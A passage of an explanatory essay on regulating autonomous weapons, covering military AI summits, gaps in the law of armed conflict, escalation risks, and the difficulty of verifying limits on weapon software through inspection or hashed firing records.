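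Governments have also held three summits on the responsible use of military AI more broadly. The United States and China both endorsed the closing statement at The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the one in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The principles were voluntary, so fear of a treaty's legal force can't explain this reluctance. An older American declaration on military AI had 58 supporters by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

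### Is the existing law enough?

There is a reasonable case against a new treaty. The law of attack applies to every weapon, whatever technology it uses, and a rule written around today's software might soon make no sense. The American government also argues that automated identification can make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. And a new treaty would be irrelevant to some of the worst errors, because existing law already covers them. In Minab, for example, it required the Americans to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target.

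The law gives less guidance to someone designing a weapon. It doesn't specify how long a drone may search or whether a gun may fire by itself at a person in a closed zone, and lawyers disagree about both. They can argue about each attack after it happens, but an army buying 10,000 drones needs to know the rules beforehand. A treaty could settle both questions. It could also require members to keep such weapons from armed groups. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that these groups could get them.

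Another gap, which neither side discusses much, is that the law of attack protects civilians and the wounded but does very little to prevent escalation. If two navies are already in an armed conflict and their automatic weapons begin sinking each other's warships, every shot may be lawful, even if neither government wanted the fight to grow. A treaty that only restated the law of attack would not solve that problem. The incidents agreement that Horowitz proposes would do more to prevent escalation.

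### Checking a promise about software

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missile numbers, because inspectors can't see from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. Under the directive, a weapon can have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and an operator may be able to switch between them from a menu. Public accounts still conflict on whether even a well-known weapon, Samsung's sentry gun, could fire by itself.

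Suppose 500 of a country's 10,000 drones carry forbidden software. Inspectors who checked 60 drones at random would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one of the 500. Random inspection works well for hardware, but the country could load the forbidden software onto all 10,000 drones the night after the inspectors left. To allow inspections, the country would also have to let foreigners study code that they could use to defeat the drones.

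In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking attacks instead of weapons. Each time a weapon fired, the army would store a record of what the operator saw and decided. It would keep the record secret but give an international body a *hash*, a short code computed from the record that would come out differently if anyone altered it. If another country later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, the army would have to produce the record, and the hash would reveal any tampering since the attack. The method protects secrets, but it can't prove that the army recorded every attack or that the operator did more than press a button. A country losing a war might also stop sending hashes.

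Some limits are easier to verify. A treaty could specify where states may station armed robots, how many they may keep near a border, or whether a fixed gun may point at a road that civilians use. These rules would restrict some harmless machines and miss some dangerous ones, but satellites or patrols could check whether states comply.

A rule can also work without inspections. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no system for checking compliance, yet no army is known to have made such lasers a regular weapon. Few generals badly wanted them, which made the rule easier to keep. Autonomy is more tempting, because it can keep a drone on course after jamming cuts its link. Armies would probably break a ban on that function in a major war. A ban on guns that shoot people without an operator is more likely to hold, since the few armies that bought sentry guns have mostly chosen to keep a person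 in control of firing anyway.
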